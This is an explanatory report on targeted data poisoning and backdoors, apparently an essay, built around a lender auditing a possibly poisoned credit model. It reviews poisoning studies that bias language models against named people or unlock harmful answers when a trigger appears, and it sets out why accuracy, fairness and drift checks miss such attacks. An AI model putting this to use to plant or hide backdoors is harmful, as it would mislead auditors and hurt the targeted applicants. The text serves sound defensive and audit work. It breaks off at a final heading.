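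Eleven of the 12 models included the item more than 70% of the time under the settings that worked best for each, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The average over all models and settings was 38.8%, and it fell to 22.0% and 12.3% on two other writing tasks. An attacker who can test many settings in advance will get closer to the higher figures. The item appeared in only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks on average, and 6.6% in the worst case. Unlike Hu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability.

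The attack's success rate depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when all the weights could change. Sun and colleagues suggest that spreading the training over every weight dilutes the effect of the poisoned records. However, they also used a step size ten times smaller when training all the weights, which could explain part of the gap, so full fine-tuning may not protect a lender.

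A backdoor of this kind affects everyone whose case involves the task. If a lender used a poisoned model to summarise loan applications, the same oddity could appear in many summaries, and an auditor could compare them. However, Sun and colleagues tested only open-ended writing in English, not tasks that end in a yes-or-no choice. Their experiments used people's names as items for the model to insert, not as triggers.

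### A named person as the trigger

Three sets of experiments used a person's name, or a mention of the person, as the trigger. The first, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), gave the phrase "Joe Biden" a positive meaning across many tasks, including ones not in the training data. A poisoned model asked to label a text as favourable or unfavourable would lean towards "favourable" if the text mentioned Biden. According to Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned records were enough in the 2023 experiments to give arbitrary phrases a negative meaning. Of the three sets, this one has the output closest to a decision, because the model can return a label.

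Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model write more negatively about Biden. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 52,000 questions and answers. When 52 of these were questions about Biden with subtly negative answers, the share of negative answers to new questions about him rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 it reached 44.5%, and adding more didn't raise it further, probably because some questions, such as which president he served under, leave little room for an opinion. Yan and colleagues call this a backdoor but note that, strictly speaking, it is targeted poisoning, because the trigger is the subject of the question rather than something added to it.

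The effect was confined to Biden. With 520 poisoned records, the share of negative answers rose by 1.5 percentage points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 points for Donald Trump. For seven other well-known people, from Jeff Bezos to Isaac Newton, it changed by no more than 1.4 points. With about 200 questions per person, even the rise for Harris amounts to roughly three answers.

The most recent experiment, reported in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), targeted Elon Musk in six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Depending on the model, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative about him, compared with between 0% and 3% of answers to questions that did not concern him. This comparison is limited because the scoring counted only negativity towards Musk, so it could not detect whether the models had also become more negative about other people. It also does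 not show how an unpoisoned model would have answered the questions about Musk, although Yan and colleagues' clean model was negative about him only 1% of the time. The proportion of poisoned records was also high, at 10% of the fine-tuning data for most of the models that Hughes and colleagues built, compared with 0.1% in Yan and colleagues' second-smallest successful attack on Biden.

A backdoor meant for one person can spread to others. In a separate test, Hughes and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful requests whenever a prompt contained one of several phrases referring to Biden. Phrases referring to Trump and Barack Obama also triggered this behaviour, up to 97% of the time. The clean records in that test were the same requests without a mention of any politician, so the training did little to teach the model to distinguish between politicians. This spread would help an auditor,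 who could look for the same behaviour in cases similar to the one under review.

All of the people targeted in these experiments are famous. A private person might be easier to target, but none of the experiments tested this. Yan and colleagues found that clean records about Biden counteracted the poisoned ones. With poisoned records making up 0.5% of the data, negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5% when they added an equal number of clean records about him, and to 13.0% when they added twice as many. They also found it easier to make a model answer negatively about the company OpenAI than about abortion, and suggest that this is because its training data contained much less about OpenAI. By that reasoning, a person with almost nothing about them on the web has little clean text to protect them. But the model would have to learn who the person is from the poisoned records alone, and might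 confuse them with others of the same name.

None of these studies showed poisoned training data causing a language model to refuse a named person a loan, a job or a visa. Yan and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues changed the tone of answers about a public figure. Zehavi and colleagues changed decisions about chosen individuals, but they edited the model's weights rather than poisoning its training data. Alparslan reversed predictions about single rows in a table by using a false copy of the row, but the attack didn't use a name. A change in tone could still affect a decision if a loan officer relied on a poisoned model's summary of the applicant. An attacker could plausibly combine these techniques into a backdoor that decides against one named applicant, but the evidence so far doesn't establish how many records that would take or how reliably it would work.

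## Why test accuracy cannot reveal the attack

The attacks described so far hardly changed clean accuracy. For example, Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision attack led the model to misclassify about two more test pictures in 1,100. This is largely because an attack that changes the outcome for one person in a million can't change an average over that million by more than a millionth.

### The accuracy bound

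Take a clean model f and a poisoned model g that give different answers for a share p of the population and the same answer for everyone else. For each person, score a model 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model's accuracy is the average of its scores, so the difference in accuracy is the average of the differences:

accuracy(f) − accuracy(g) = average of (score of f − score of g)

Where the models give the same answer, they have the same score and the difference is 0. Where their answers differ, it is 1, 0 or −1. At most a share p of the differences are therefore non-zero, and none is larger than 1 in size, which means that

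|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ p

The proof doesn't depend on the model or the method of attack, so it holds for edited weights as well as poisoned data. It also holds for any other average of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a lender's refusal rate or a model's average confidence. The gap equals p only if the clean model was right about everyone whose outcome changed. An attack that accidentally corrects some mistakes while causing others will have a smaller effect on accuracy, or none.

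Two models can have equal accuracy and still disagree about many people. If both are 95% accurate but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 10% of the population.

### One applicant in a million

Suppose a lender's model will decide on 1,000,000 applicants and an attacker has targeted one of them. The lender tests the model on a random sample of 10,000 of these applicants. The sample has a 1% chance of including the target. In the other 99% of cases, the test result is the same as it would have been without the attack.

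If the target is in the sample, one extra wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy by 1/10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. But the result depends much more on which other applicants happen to be in the sample. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a model with accuracy a tested on n people, it is

√(a(1 − a)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000) ≈ 0.0022

if the model is 95% accurate. That is 0.22 percentage points, about 22 times the effect of the target. The model makes about 500 mistakes in a test of this size, and the target accounts for at most one of them.

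To have a 95% chance of including the target, the lender would have to test 95% of the population, or 950,000 people. The model's wrong answer about the target would then be one of about 47,500 errors.

### What a perfect result leaves open

Now suppose the lender can do more than count mistakes. Investigators examine each of the 10,000 decisions thoroughly enough to know whether an attacker altered it, and they find that none was altered. If the true share of altered decisions is r, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. The convention is to rule out any value of r for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

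(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 checks, r is 0.03%, so a perfect result is still compatible with about 300 altered decisions in the million.

The 0.03% risk is for an applicant picked at random, and the lender could reasonably ignore it for such a person. Attackers choose their targets, so the figure doesn't apply to someone with a determined enemy. It also doesn't apply to someone whose complaint prompted the audit.

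### How poisoned models score on benchmarks

Experiments on language models are consistent with the arithmetic. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in command-running agents through their pretraining data and gave the models standard tests of common sense and school science. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The gap was less than one point at every model size they trained. After post-training, they tested how well the models turned requests into commands. The poisoned models got the first token right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. The clean scores come from a single training run, so small differences in either direction mean little. Ordinary benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor could not affect the scores.

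Model poisoning can have the same result. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

A broader attack is more likely to affect the scores. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmful medical advice. One version, trained to discourage vaccination, recommended a vaccine for 20.4% of patients, compared with 99.5% for a version fine-tuned on good advice. Another suggested dangerous drug combinations for 60.2% of patients, compared with 0.5% for the clean version. A third ordered unnecessary scans. The table gives each version's accuracy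 on three sets of medical questions, first after clean fine-tuning and then after poisoned fine-tuning.

| Poisoned behaviour | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging vaccination | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Dangerous drug combinations | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Unnecessary scans | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

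Yang and colleagues describe the scores as being at the same level, but by their own standard errors, two of the nine changes are too large to be due to chance: the vaccination model's drop on MedMCQA and the drug model's drop on PubMedQA. These attacks were not subtle, since the models learned only from poisoned answers and gave bad advice to most patients. Even so, an auditor would need a clean version of the same model to notice the drops. The drug model's 61.2% on PubMedQA looks suspicious next to its clean version's 67.7%, but another clean model scored 61.6%. An auditor who knew to ask the model about vaccines or drug combinations would have found the problem much faster.

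### What aggregate tests do catch

Indiscriminate poisoning usually does enough damage to show up in these tests, whereas Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two kinds of damage on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They trained three simple types of model on 8,000 pictures and tested them on 2,000. When they gave 20% of the training pictures random wrong labels, logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy on the digits. They also planted a backdoor by adding a white square to some training pictures and changing the labels of those pictures. The backdoor succeeded at least 96.7% of the time in every setup, usually with accuracy close to that of the clean model. The largest loss was 3.3 points, in a model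 trained with the square on 20% of its pictures. That is about three and a half standard errors for a test of this size, so a comparison with the clean model would probably have caught it. An attacker could have avoided this by using fewer pictures, since the same type of model lost only half a point when 5% of the pictures carried the square.

Accuracy can miss crude attacks too. The random forest in the same experiments never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy, even when a fifth of the labels were wrong. With 2,000 test pictures, that loss is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

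### Larger test sets

A lender's obvious response is to test more people or measure something other than accuracy. The table estimates how many of the million applicants an attack would have to affect before each check would probably detect it.

| Check | Affected people needed, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 10,000 people | about 6,100 |
| Accuracy on 100,000 people | about 1,800 |
| Accuracy within the right subgroup of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are tested | about 800 |
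| Refusal rate over 10,000 decisions, if the model normally refuses 20% | about 11,000 |

"Probably" here means an 80% chance of detecting a real attack, with a false alarm in 5% of tests on a clean model. To be detected at that rate, an attack has to change most of these figures by about 2.8 standard errors. The estimates are generous to the lender because they assume that it knows exactly how a clean model would perform and that the attack only turns right decisions into wrong ones or, in the last row, approvals into refusals.

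Testing ten times as many people makes the smallest detectable group only about three times smaller, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the lender tested the entire population, there would be no sampling error, and the attack would lower accuracy by exactly 0.0001 percentage points. The lender could notice that drop only by knowing exactly how many people the clean model classifies correctly.

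### Subgroup and fairness metrics

Measuring accuracy separately for each group makes a small attack easier to see. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish target damage, the rise in the error rate within the group under attack, from collateral damage, the rise among everyone else. If the group makes up a share s of the population, it follows that

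overall rise in error = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage

When the targeted group's share of the test set, s, is tiny, overall accuracy measures almost only the errors the attack causes outside that group, which the attacker is trying to keep at zero. Measuring accuracy on the group alone removes the factor s, provided the auditor picks the right group.

It is hard for an auditor to know which group to test if the attacker chose it. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used 126 poisoned records to raise the error rate to 74% on one cluster of CIFAR-10 pictures, with little change elsewhere. They formed the clusters by grouping pictures that a neural network represents similarly, so a cluster need not match any category an auditor would think to test. They also attacked a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They defined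 these groups by combinations of education, race and gender, and each group had between 10 and 100 members. Adding one falsely labelled record for every member raised the error rate by 47 percentage points in the worst-affected group, and by an average of 15 points across the ten worst.

Groups this small are difficult to test. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a 15-point gap between a subgroup and the rest. Their test confirmed the gap in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 people, but in only about 9% when it had five. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more people. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for medical risk models, estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap requires roughly 8,000 people per group. Its simulations suggest the requirement is slightly higher, since the chance was 73% with 8,000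 people per group and 88% with 12,000. None of the study's 78 patient groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients and the smallest had 30.

The test fails for a group of one. If a model refuses 20% of all applicants, it has a 20% chance of refusing any given person even without bias, so a single refusal can't meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the general point that a small group may give no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity.

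Some fairness measures exclude small groups by design. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted to catch models that look fair on race and on gender separately but not on combinations of the two. An example is a model that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, and refuses every black woman. Their definition covers a large collection of groups, and a model passes if every group satisfies

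α × β ≤ γ

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. Since β can't exceed 1, a group with a share smaller than γ always passes. With a tolerance of 0.005, the model could refuse every member of a group of 4,000 in the million and still count as fair.

Kearns and colleagues include α because nobody can estimate an approval rate reliably from a handful of people. They also explain that a fairness test can't cover every possible group, because an auditor can always define a group afterwards as exactly the people the model got wrong, and any model that makes mistakes is unfair to that group. The same problem affects an auditor who searches many groups for signs of poisoning. If the auditor tests 1,000 clean groups with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 will look suspicious.

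A fairness report that finds no problem in a very small group is therefore not evidence that the group is safe. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such a group unresolved and looking at other evidence, including how the decision procedure works and which features it uses.

### Confidence scores

Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. Unlike test accuracy, this score concerns a single decision, but a poisoned answer can still score high. When Shafahi and colleagues' attack succeeded, the model's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%.

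High confidence in the right answer before an attack doesn't protect a picture either. Xu and colleagues compared two sets of aeroplane pictures that they tried to make a model classify as birds. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the first set, where a clean model's average confidence in the right answer was 99.85%, and 91% of the time on the second, where it was 99.99%. They had limited the second set to pictures with confidence above 98%, so low confidence might still be a warning sign.

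The two sets did differ in how steadily the model had learned them. Xu and colleagues trained a clean model 100 times and recorded how often it classified each picture correctly over the course of training. The average was 99.6% for the targets that were harder to attack and 92.5% for the easier ones. This measure could help a lender decide which cases to protect, but it requires training the model many times, and it did not work consistently on a second dataset with 200 classes. It also requires the right answer for each case, although the researchers found that the model's most frequent answer is a reasonable substitute. Its main limitation is that it measures how vulnerable a case is and does not show whether anyone has attacked it.

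### Monitoring for drift

Many organisations monitor a deployed model for drift, a change over time in the inputs it receives or the decisions it makes. If the poison was there when the lender first trained the model, this monitoring has no clean period to compare with. If the poison arrived later, one extra refusal is too few to notice, because at a normal refusal rate of 20%, the number of refusals in a batch of 10,000 decisions has a standard error of 40.

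Comparing individual decisions is more useful. A lender that has kept the previous version of its model can run an applicant's file through both versions. If the decisions differ, someone should find out why. The difference alone is weak evidence of an attack, because by the earlier calculation, two unpoisoned models with 95% accuracy could disagree about up to 100,000 of the million applicants. And if the attack predates both versions, they may give the same wrong decision.

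### Testing the target

An auditor who already knows which person to worry about can test that person directly instead of using a random sample. This works well if the auditor can establish the right outcome without relying on the model. At a passport gate, for example, an officer can confirm who the traveller is and then try several photographs. Zehavi and colleagues' backdoor for hiding a person made the system fail on at least 97% of comparisons, so a few attempts would reveal a problem. Their other backdoor, which merges two people, would pass this test because the system still matches each person's photographs with one another. To find it, the auditor would have to compare the traveller's photographs with the other person's. A backdoor with a separate trigger also won't show up unless the tester supplies the trigger, and cryptographers have designed some that no feasible amount of testing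 would find.

The right decision on a loan depends on whether the applicant would have repaid it, and nobody can find that out after a refusal. The auditor can ask an experienced loan officer to assess the file without seeing the model's decision, but that gives only a second opinion. Running the file through the same model again just repeats the decision being checked.

An auditor who proves that the decision was wrong still has not shown that an attacker caused it. In the invented population, a model with 95% accuracy makes about 50,000 wrong decisions, and the attacker caused one of them. If the auditor knows nothing else about the applicant, learning that the decision was wrong raises the probability that the attacker targeted this applicant from one in a million to about one in 50,000.

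## Setting the scope of an audit

If an auditor can't tell from a decision whether somebody rigged it, they have to look at how the lender built the model, and that investigation could go on indefinitely. It helps to settle in writing first whose decisions to examine, which attackers to consider, what access the lender will give, and what result would count as assurance.

### Whose decisions to examine

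An audit can start with refused applicants who complain, but to catch fraud it must also include approvals, probably beginning with the largest loans. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who alters the bank's training data so that his own application succeeds. An audit based only on complaints would miss that decision, because nobody complains about it, at least until he stops repaying the loan.

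Auditors don't know how often attackers use poisoning to target one person. The evidence that poisoning can change one person's outcome comes from experiments, and the documented attacks on Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal did not aim at an individual. The figure of one target in a million applicants was an assumption. An auditor can still ask who would gain from a particular decision and whether that person had a chance to tamper with the training data.

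If there are too many cases to check, the auditor could begin with the people whose outcomes are easiest to change. Xu and colleagues offer several ways to estimate this without running an attack. One is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the measure of steady learning described earlier. They tested each picture 4,000 times, once after each of 40 passes through the data in 100 training runs. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a picture of a car that the models classified correctly in 99.9% of tests, and 90% of the time on one they classified correctly in 68% of tests.

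Another measure, poisoning distance, needs only the weights θ of a clean model. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target t with the wrong label y. Moving the weights against g makes the wrong answer more likely, and the distance δ is the smallest step that produces it:

δ = min {η > 0 : f(t; θ − ηg) = y}

Xu and colleagues also calculate the smallest share of poisoned records that could make training settle on the altered weights. Training settles where the gradients cancel out, so the poisoned records' gradients have to offset those of the clean records, and each record's gradient can only be so large. Keeping poisoned records below this share does not guarantee safety, because the attacker might get the same wrong answer from different weights that need fewer records.

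These two measures can show which wrong answer is easiest to induce. For pictures of ships, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with the easiest wrong class, where the average distance was 0.085, and 67% of the time with the hardest, where it was 0.119. For horses, the distances wrongly predicted which class would be easier. A loan decision has only one wrong answer, so each applicant would have a single distance.

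An auditor could rank applicants by either steadiness or distance and examine the most vulnerable first. Xu and colleagues suggest inspecting those cases by hand or checking whether several models agree on them. The target seems to matter more than the amount of poison. Attacks on the ten least steady pictures succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned, while attacks on the ten steadiest succeeded 64% of the time with 1% poisoned and 73% with 5%.

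The ranking separates extreme cases better than ordinary ones. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, compared with −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. In one test on the dataset with 200 classes, gradient matching had a success rate of 66% on the steadiest pictures and 25% on the least steady, the opposite of what was expected. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training pictures, 500 per class. A lender with a few thousand files might have the same problem.

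An auditor also rarely has a model that is known to be clean. If an attack has already succeeded, the model may consistently give the wrong answer, so the victim will look safe.

### Attackers and access

Where an auditor looks depends on which attacker they suspect. Training records are the main evidence when the auditor suspects a data supplier, but the weights matter at least as much when the suspect is a hired trainer or the publisher of a downloaded model. The auditor's access then limits which of these suspects they can investigate.

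| Access | What the auditor can try | What they can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit the applicant's file and variations of it | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Final weights | Search for backdoors and measure how easily the decision changes | Which records caused the behaviour |
| Checkpoints saved during training | Find out when the decision changed | What happened before the first checkpoint |
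| Training records, code and settings | Screen the records and retrain without suspicious ones | Tampering with a downloaded starting model, or with records before the handover |

If the lender offers only queries, the auditor should say at the outset that the audit can't rule out poisoned training data.

### Estimating the poison budget

The poison budget is the number or share of training records that an attacker could add, remove or alter. Suppose a lender trains its model on 12,000 past loan files from 300 brokers, each of whom can upload at most 40. The auditor can vouch for all but three of the brokers. If those three work together, they control 3 × 40 = 120 records, or 1% of the data. A defence that withstands up to 50 altered records would not cover an attack of that size. Some defences keep each supplier's records together and count suppliers instead of records. The budget is then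 three suppliers, whether each broker altered one file or all 40.

The type of change matters too. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) distinguishes attackers who add, remove, relabel or replace records. A broker may only be able to add records, while an insider could replace them. Some defences count a replacement as a removal and an addition, so 120 replacements would need a budget of 240 changes. Removing records can also help an attacker. In Alparslan's tests, a genuine duplicate of the target's row defeated a single false copy, so an attacker might want to delete the duplicate first. None of these counts covers an attacker who edits the model's weights.

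The estimate of 120 also assumes that one person can't open many accounts. Suppose an account costs €5 and requires only an email address. Someone who stands to gain €20,000 from a loan could open 4,000 accounts before losing money. The lender would notice 160,000 new files, but it might not notice 2,000 files from 50 extra accounts, which would cost the attacker €250. Counting by supplier doesn't help, because each fake account looks like a new supplier.

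If the lender checks every broker's licence and a convincing fake costs €2,000, the same attacker can afford only ten accounts, or 400 records. Where identity checks are weak, the auditor should base the budget on how many accounts one person could afford rather than on how many look suspicious.

### What a fixed percentage of bad data means

A lender might instead promise that at most 1% of its records are bad. That limit would allow 120 bad records today and 12,000 if the training set grew to 1.2 million, yet some of the attacks described earlier needed only one.

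Gao and colleagues proved that protection depends on how the attacker's budget grows with the training set. Their attacker knows the target in advance and can replace b of the m training records. They assume that a model could learn the task to any desired accuracy from enough clean data. If b/m shrinks towards zero as m grows, some training method protects almost everyone once the training set is large enough. That method can also certify each prediction, with a proven count of the records an attacker would have to change to reverse it.

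A simpler version of the argument, without certificates, shows why. The lender trains on a random sample of k = √(m/b) records and ignores the rest. The chance that the sample contains any poisoned record is at most

k × b/m = √(b/m)

The table compares a budget that grows with the square root of m with one that stays at 1%.

| Training records | Sample size, budget √m | Chance of poison, budget √m | Sample size, budget 1% | Chance of poison, budget 1% |
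|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 3.2% | 10 | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 10% |

With the slower-growing budget, the sample becomes both larger and safer as the dataset grows, but more data doesn't help if the budget is a fixed 1%. No lender would train on ten records, or even 100, so this argument is only about what is possible in principle. It also fails if the attacker can predict which records the lender will sample.

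Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker who changes a fixed percentage of the training records can defeat other methods too. In their example, records labeled "repaid" form a ring above a second ring of records labeled "defaulted", and a flat boundary separates the two. The attacker picks a target on the upper ring and reverses the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower ring. A tilted boundary now fits every record and puts the target on the wrong side. Honest data from a slightly different population would look exactly the same, so a method that learns accurately from honest data will also learn the attacker's version. The attacker can do this to almost anyone on the rings, however small the percentage, if the training set is large enough.

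This result applies only to methods whose error on clean data shrinks towards zero as the data grows. A method can avoid total failure if it refuses to learn patterns as small as the attacker's budget. Hanneke and colleagues showed that the best achievable error, on the worst-case data, is then proportional to

d × η

where η is the poisoned share and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible combination. For the rings, d is 3, so 1% of poison means an error of a few per cent and not nearly 100%. A linear credit score with 20 inputs and a constant has a d of 21. Leaving aside the constant of proportionality, its error would be about 21% with 1% of poison and 2.1% with 0.1%. For a large neural network, d is so big that the formula promises nothing.

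Ignoring small patterns also means ignoring the small groups of genuine cases that Feldman described. In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate models, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two standard methods for reducing overfitting did not help.

All these proofs assume that some rule gets every clean case right, which is never true of loans. Hanneke and colleagues also studied tasks where even the best rule makes mistakes. They proved that for any training method that uses no randomness, there is a task on which an attacker can raise the trained model's error rate to at least twice the best rule's, for example to 10% when the best rule's is 5%.

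An auditor should therefore ask for the attacker's budget as a number of records and find out how it would change as the lender collects more data. If the lender in the example grew to 120,000 files by adding only trustworthy brokers, the three doubtful brokers would still control 120 records, and their share would fall to 0.1%. If anyone could open an account, the attacker's share might not fall at all.

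### What would count as assurance

The auditor should choose the standard of evidence before seeing any results, because someone who keeps trying new checks will eventually find something odd even in a clean model. For the invented lender, a strong standard would be a proof that no change to 120 or fewer records could have reversed the decision to refuse the applicant. A weaker standard would be to retrain the model several times without the three brokers' files and get the same refusal each time. Screening the records and finding nothing suspicious is weaker still, because a clean-label attack is designed to pass inspection.

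Even the proof would show only that the loan refusal did not depend on those records. The model could still be wrong about whether the applicant would have repaid.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves a lot to the provider's judgement on poisoning. It calls for measures "where appropriate", sets no poison budget and does not mention attacks on individuals. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but targeted poisoning barely changes that figure.

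The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) acknowledged that current methods of securing AI models have limits. Providers may be able to comply by adding protections outside the model, but the centre warned that this might not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging technologies.

These duties do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that deployed a poisoned model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never have to meet Article 15.

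The Act also gives people a right to ask an organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers most Annex III systems and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendments did not postpone this article, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. However, the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether someone refused credit can use the right before then.

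The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may already give applicants a similar right. In a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, not just hand over an algorithm. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

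An explanation of how a model used an applicant's data doesn't necessarily reveal anything about its training records, but knowing how changes to the applicant's data would have changed the result could give the auditor a lead. If a trivial change to the file turns a refusal into an approval, and the model approves nearly everyone with a similar file, it may have learned an exception for that applicant. A model that hasn't been poisoned can also behave this way near its decision boundary, so the auditor would still need the training records to find the cause.

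## Checking where the training data came from

Suppose the lender hands over a folder of 12,000 loan files and says it trained its model on them. Evidence of provenance can support three separate claims: that the named brokers supplied the files, that nobody has changed them since, and that the lender trained the model on these files and no others. Good evidence for one claim may be useless for the others. For example, an email with a loan file attached shows which broker sent it, but not whether an employee later edited the lender's copy or whether the lender used it to train the model.

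### From the broker to the model

When a broker uploads a loan file, the broker's software can compute the file's hash, a short string derived from its contents. With the common hash function SHA-256, the string is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the applicant's income gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who kept the original hash can therefore tell whether the file has changed, though not what changed.

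Anyone can compute a hash, so the broker also has to sign it. The broker keeps a long secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the hash with the private key to make a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the broker's private key signed exactly this file. That person could still have stolen the key or opened the account under a false name.

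The loan file also needs a label saying whether the borrower repaid before it can serve as a training record. That label comes later, probably from the lender's own payment system. If only the brokers sign, an insider can change "repaid" to "defaulted" without invalidating any signature. The payment system should therefore sign each outcome together with the hash of its loan file.

Before training, the lender cleans the data, for example by converting currencies or filling in missing fields. Each change gives the file a new hash, so the broker's signature no longer matches it. The lender has to keep the original file and record the old hash, the new hash, the program that made the change and the person who ran it. An auditor can then run the same program on the original and compare the result with the lender's cleaned file.

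These entries belong in an append-only log, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Altering or deleting an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. But this reveals tampering only if someone outside the lender's control has a copy of a recent hash. Otherwise, an insider with enough access can alter an entry and recompute the rest of the log in seconds. The lender could send the latest hash, which is only 64 characters long, to its auditor every night.

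On the day of training, the lender hashes the complete list of record hashes and logs the result, along with hashes of the training program, the starting weights and the finished weights. Some models, such as those Alparslan tested, read a table of labelled rows each time they make a decision. For these, the lender should log a hash of the table with every decision. If an attacker later deleted a planted row, the table would no longer match the log. The lender would still need an old copy of the table to find out which row is missing.

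Much of this is standard official advice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued *AI Data Security* with international partners in May 2025. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it covers risks from the data supply chain, deliberate poisoning and data drift. Its ten steps include checking that sources are reliable, verifying data in storage and in transit, signing trusted revisions, controlling access and encrypting the data. An auditor can ask the lender for evidence of each step. Encryption and access controls keep outsiders away from the files, but they don't prevent a broker from supplying a poisoned file.

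### Genuine data can still be poisoned

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good sign of trustworthy data. This is reasonable for weather reports, but less reassuring when the source may gain from one loan decision.

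Clean-label poisoning passes all the checks described so far. The attacker did supply the record, nobody has changed it since, and its label is correct. If the lender computes the hash after the poisoning, any later correction to the data will fail the hash check.

Data from the web is harder to authenticate because websites change hands. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Collections such as LAION-400M consist of links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. An attacker who buys an expired domain can replace a picture after the collection's curators have processed it, without changing its web address. Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would have cost about $60.

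If the curators publish a hash with each link, a developer can reject any picture that has changed. The developer will also lose some good data, because the check rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized.

Hashes don't stop the other attack in the same paper, which targets periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before the snapshot. Volunteers may soon reverse the edit, but the snapshot keeps it, and the developer's copy will still match the hash. Including edits only after they have survived for a while would help more.

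Later research has made such small gaps in verification more worrying. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models using only 250 documents, so a developer who has verified 99.99% of a web-scale collection may still have left enough documents unchecked for an attack.

Downloaded weights have the same weakness as downloaded data. Minnich and colleagues warn that poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer. A publisher's signature on a checkpoint shows who released it, but the publisher may be the attacker. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes planting hidden behaviour in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The auditor should at least check that the deployed weights have the same hash as the weights the lender logged at the end of training.

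### Proof of training data

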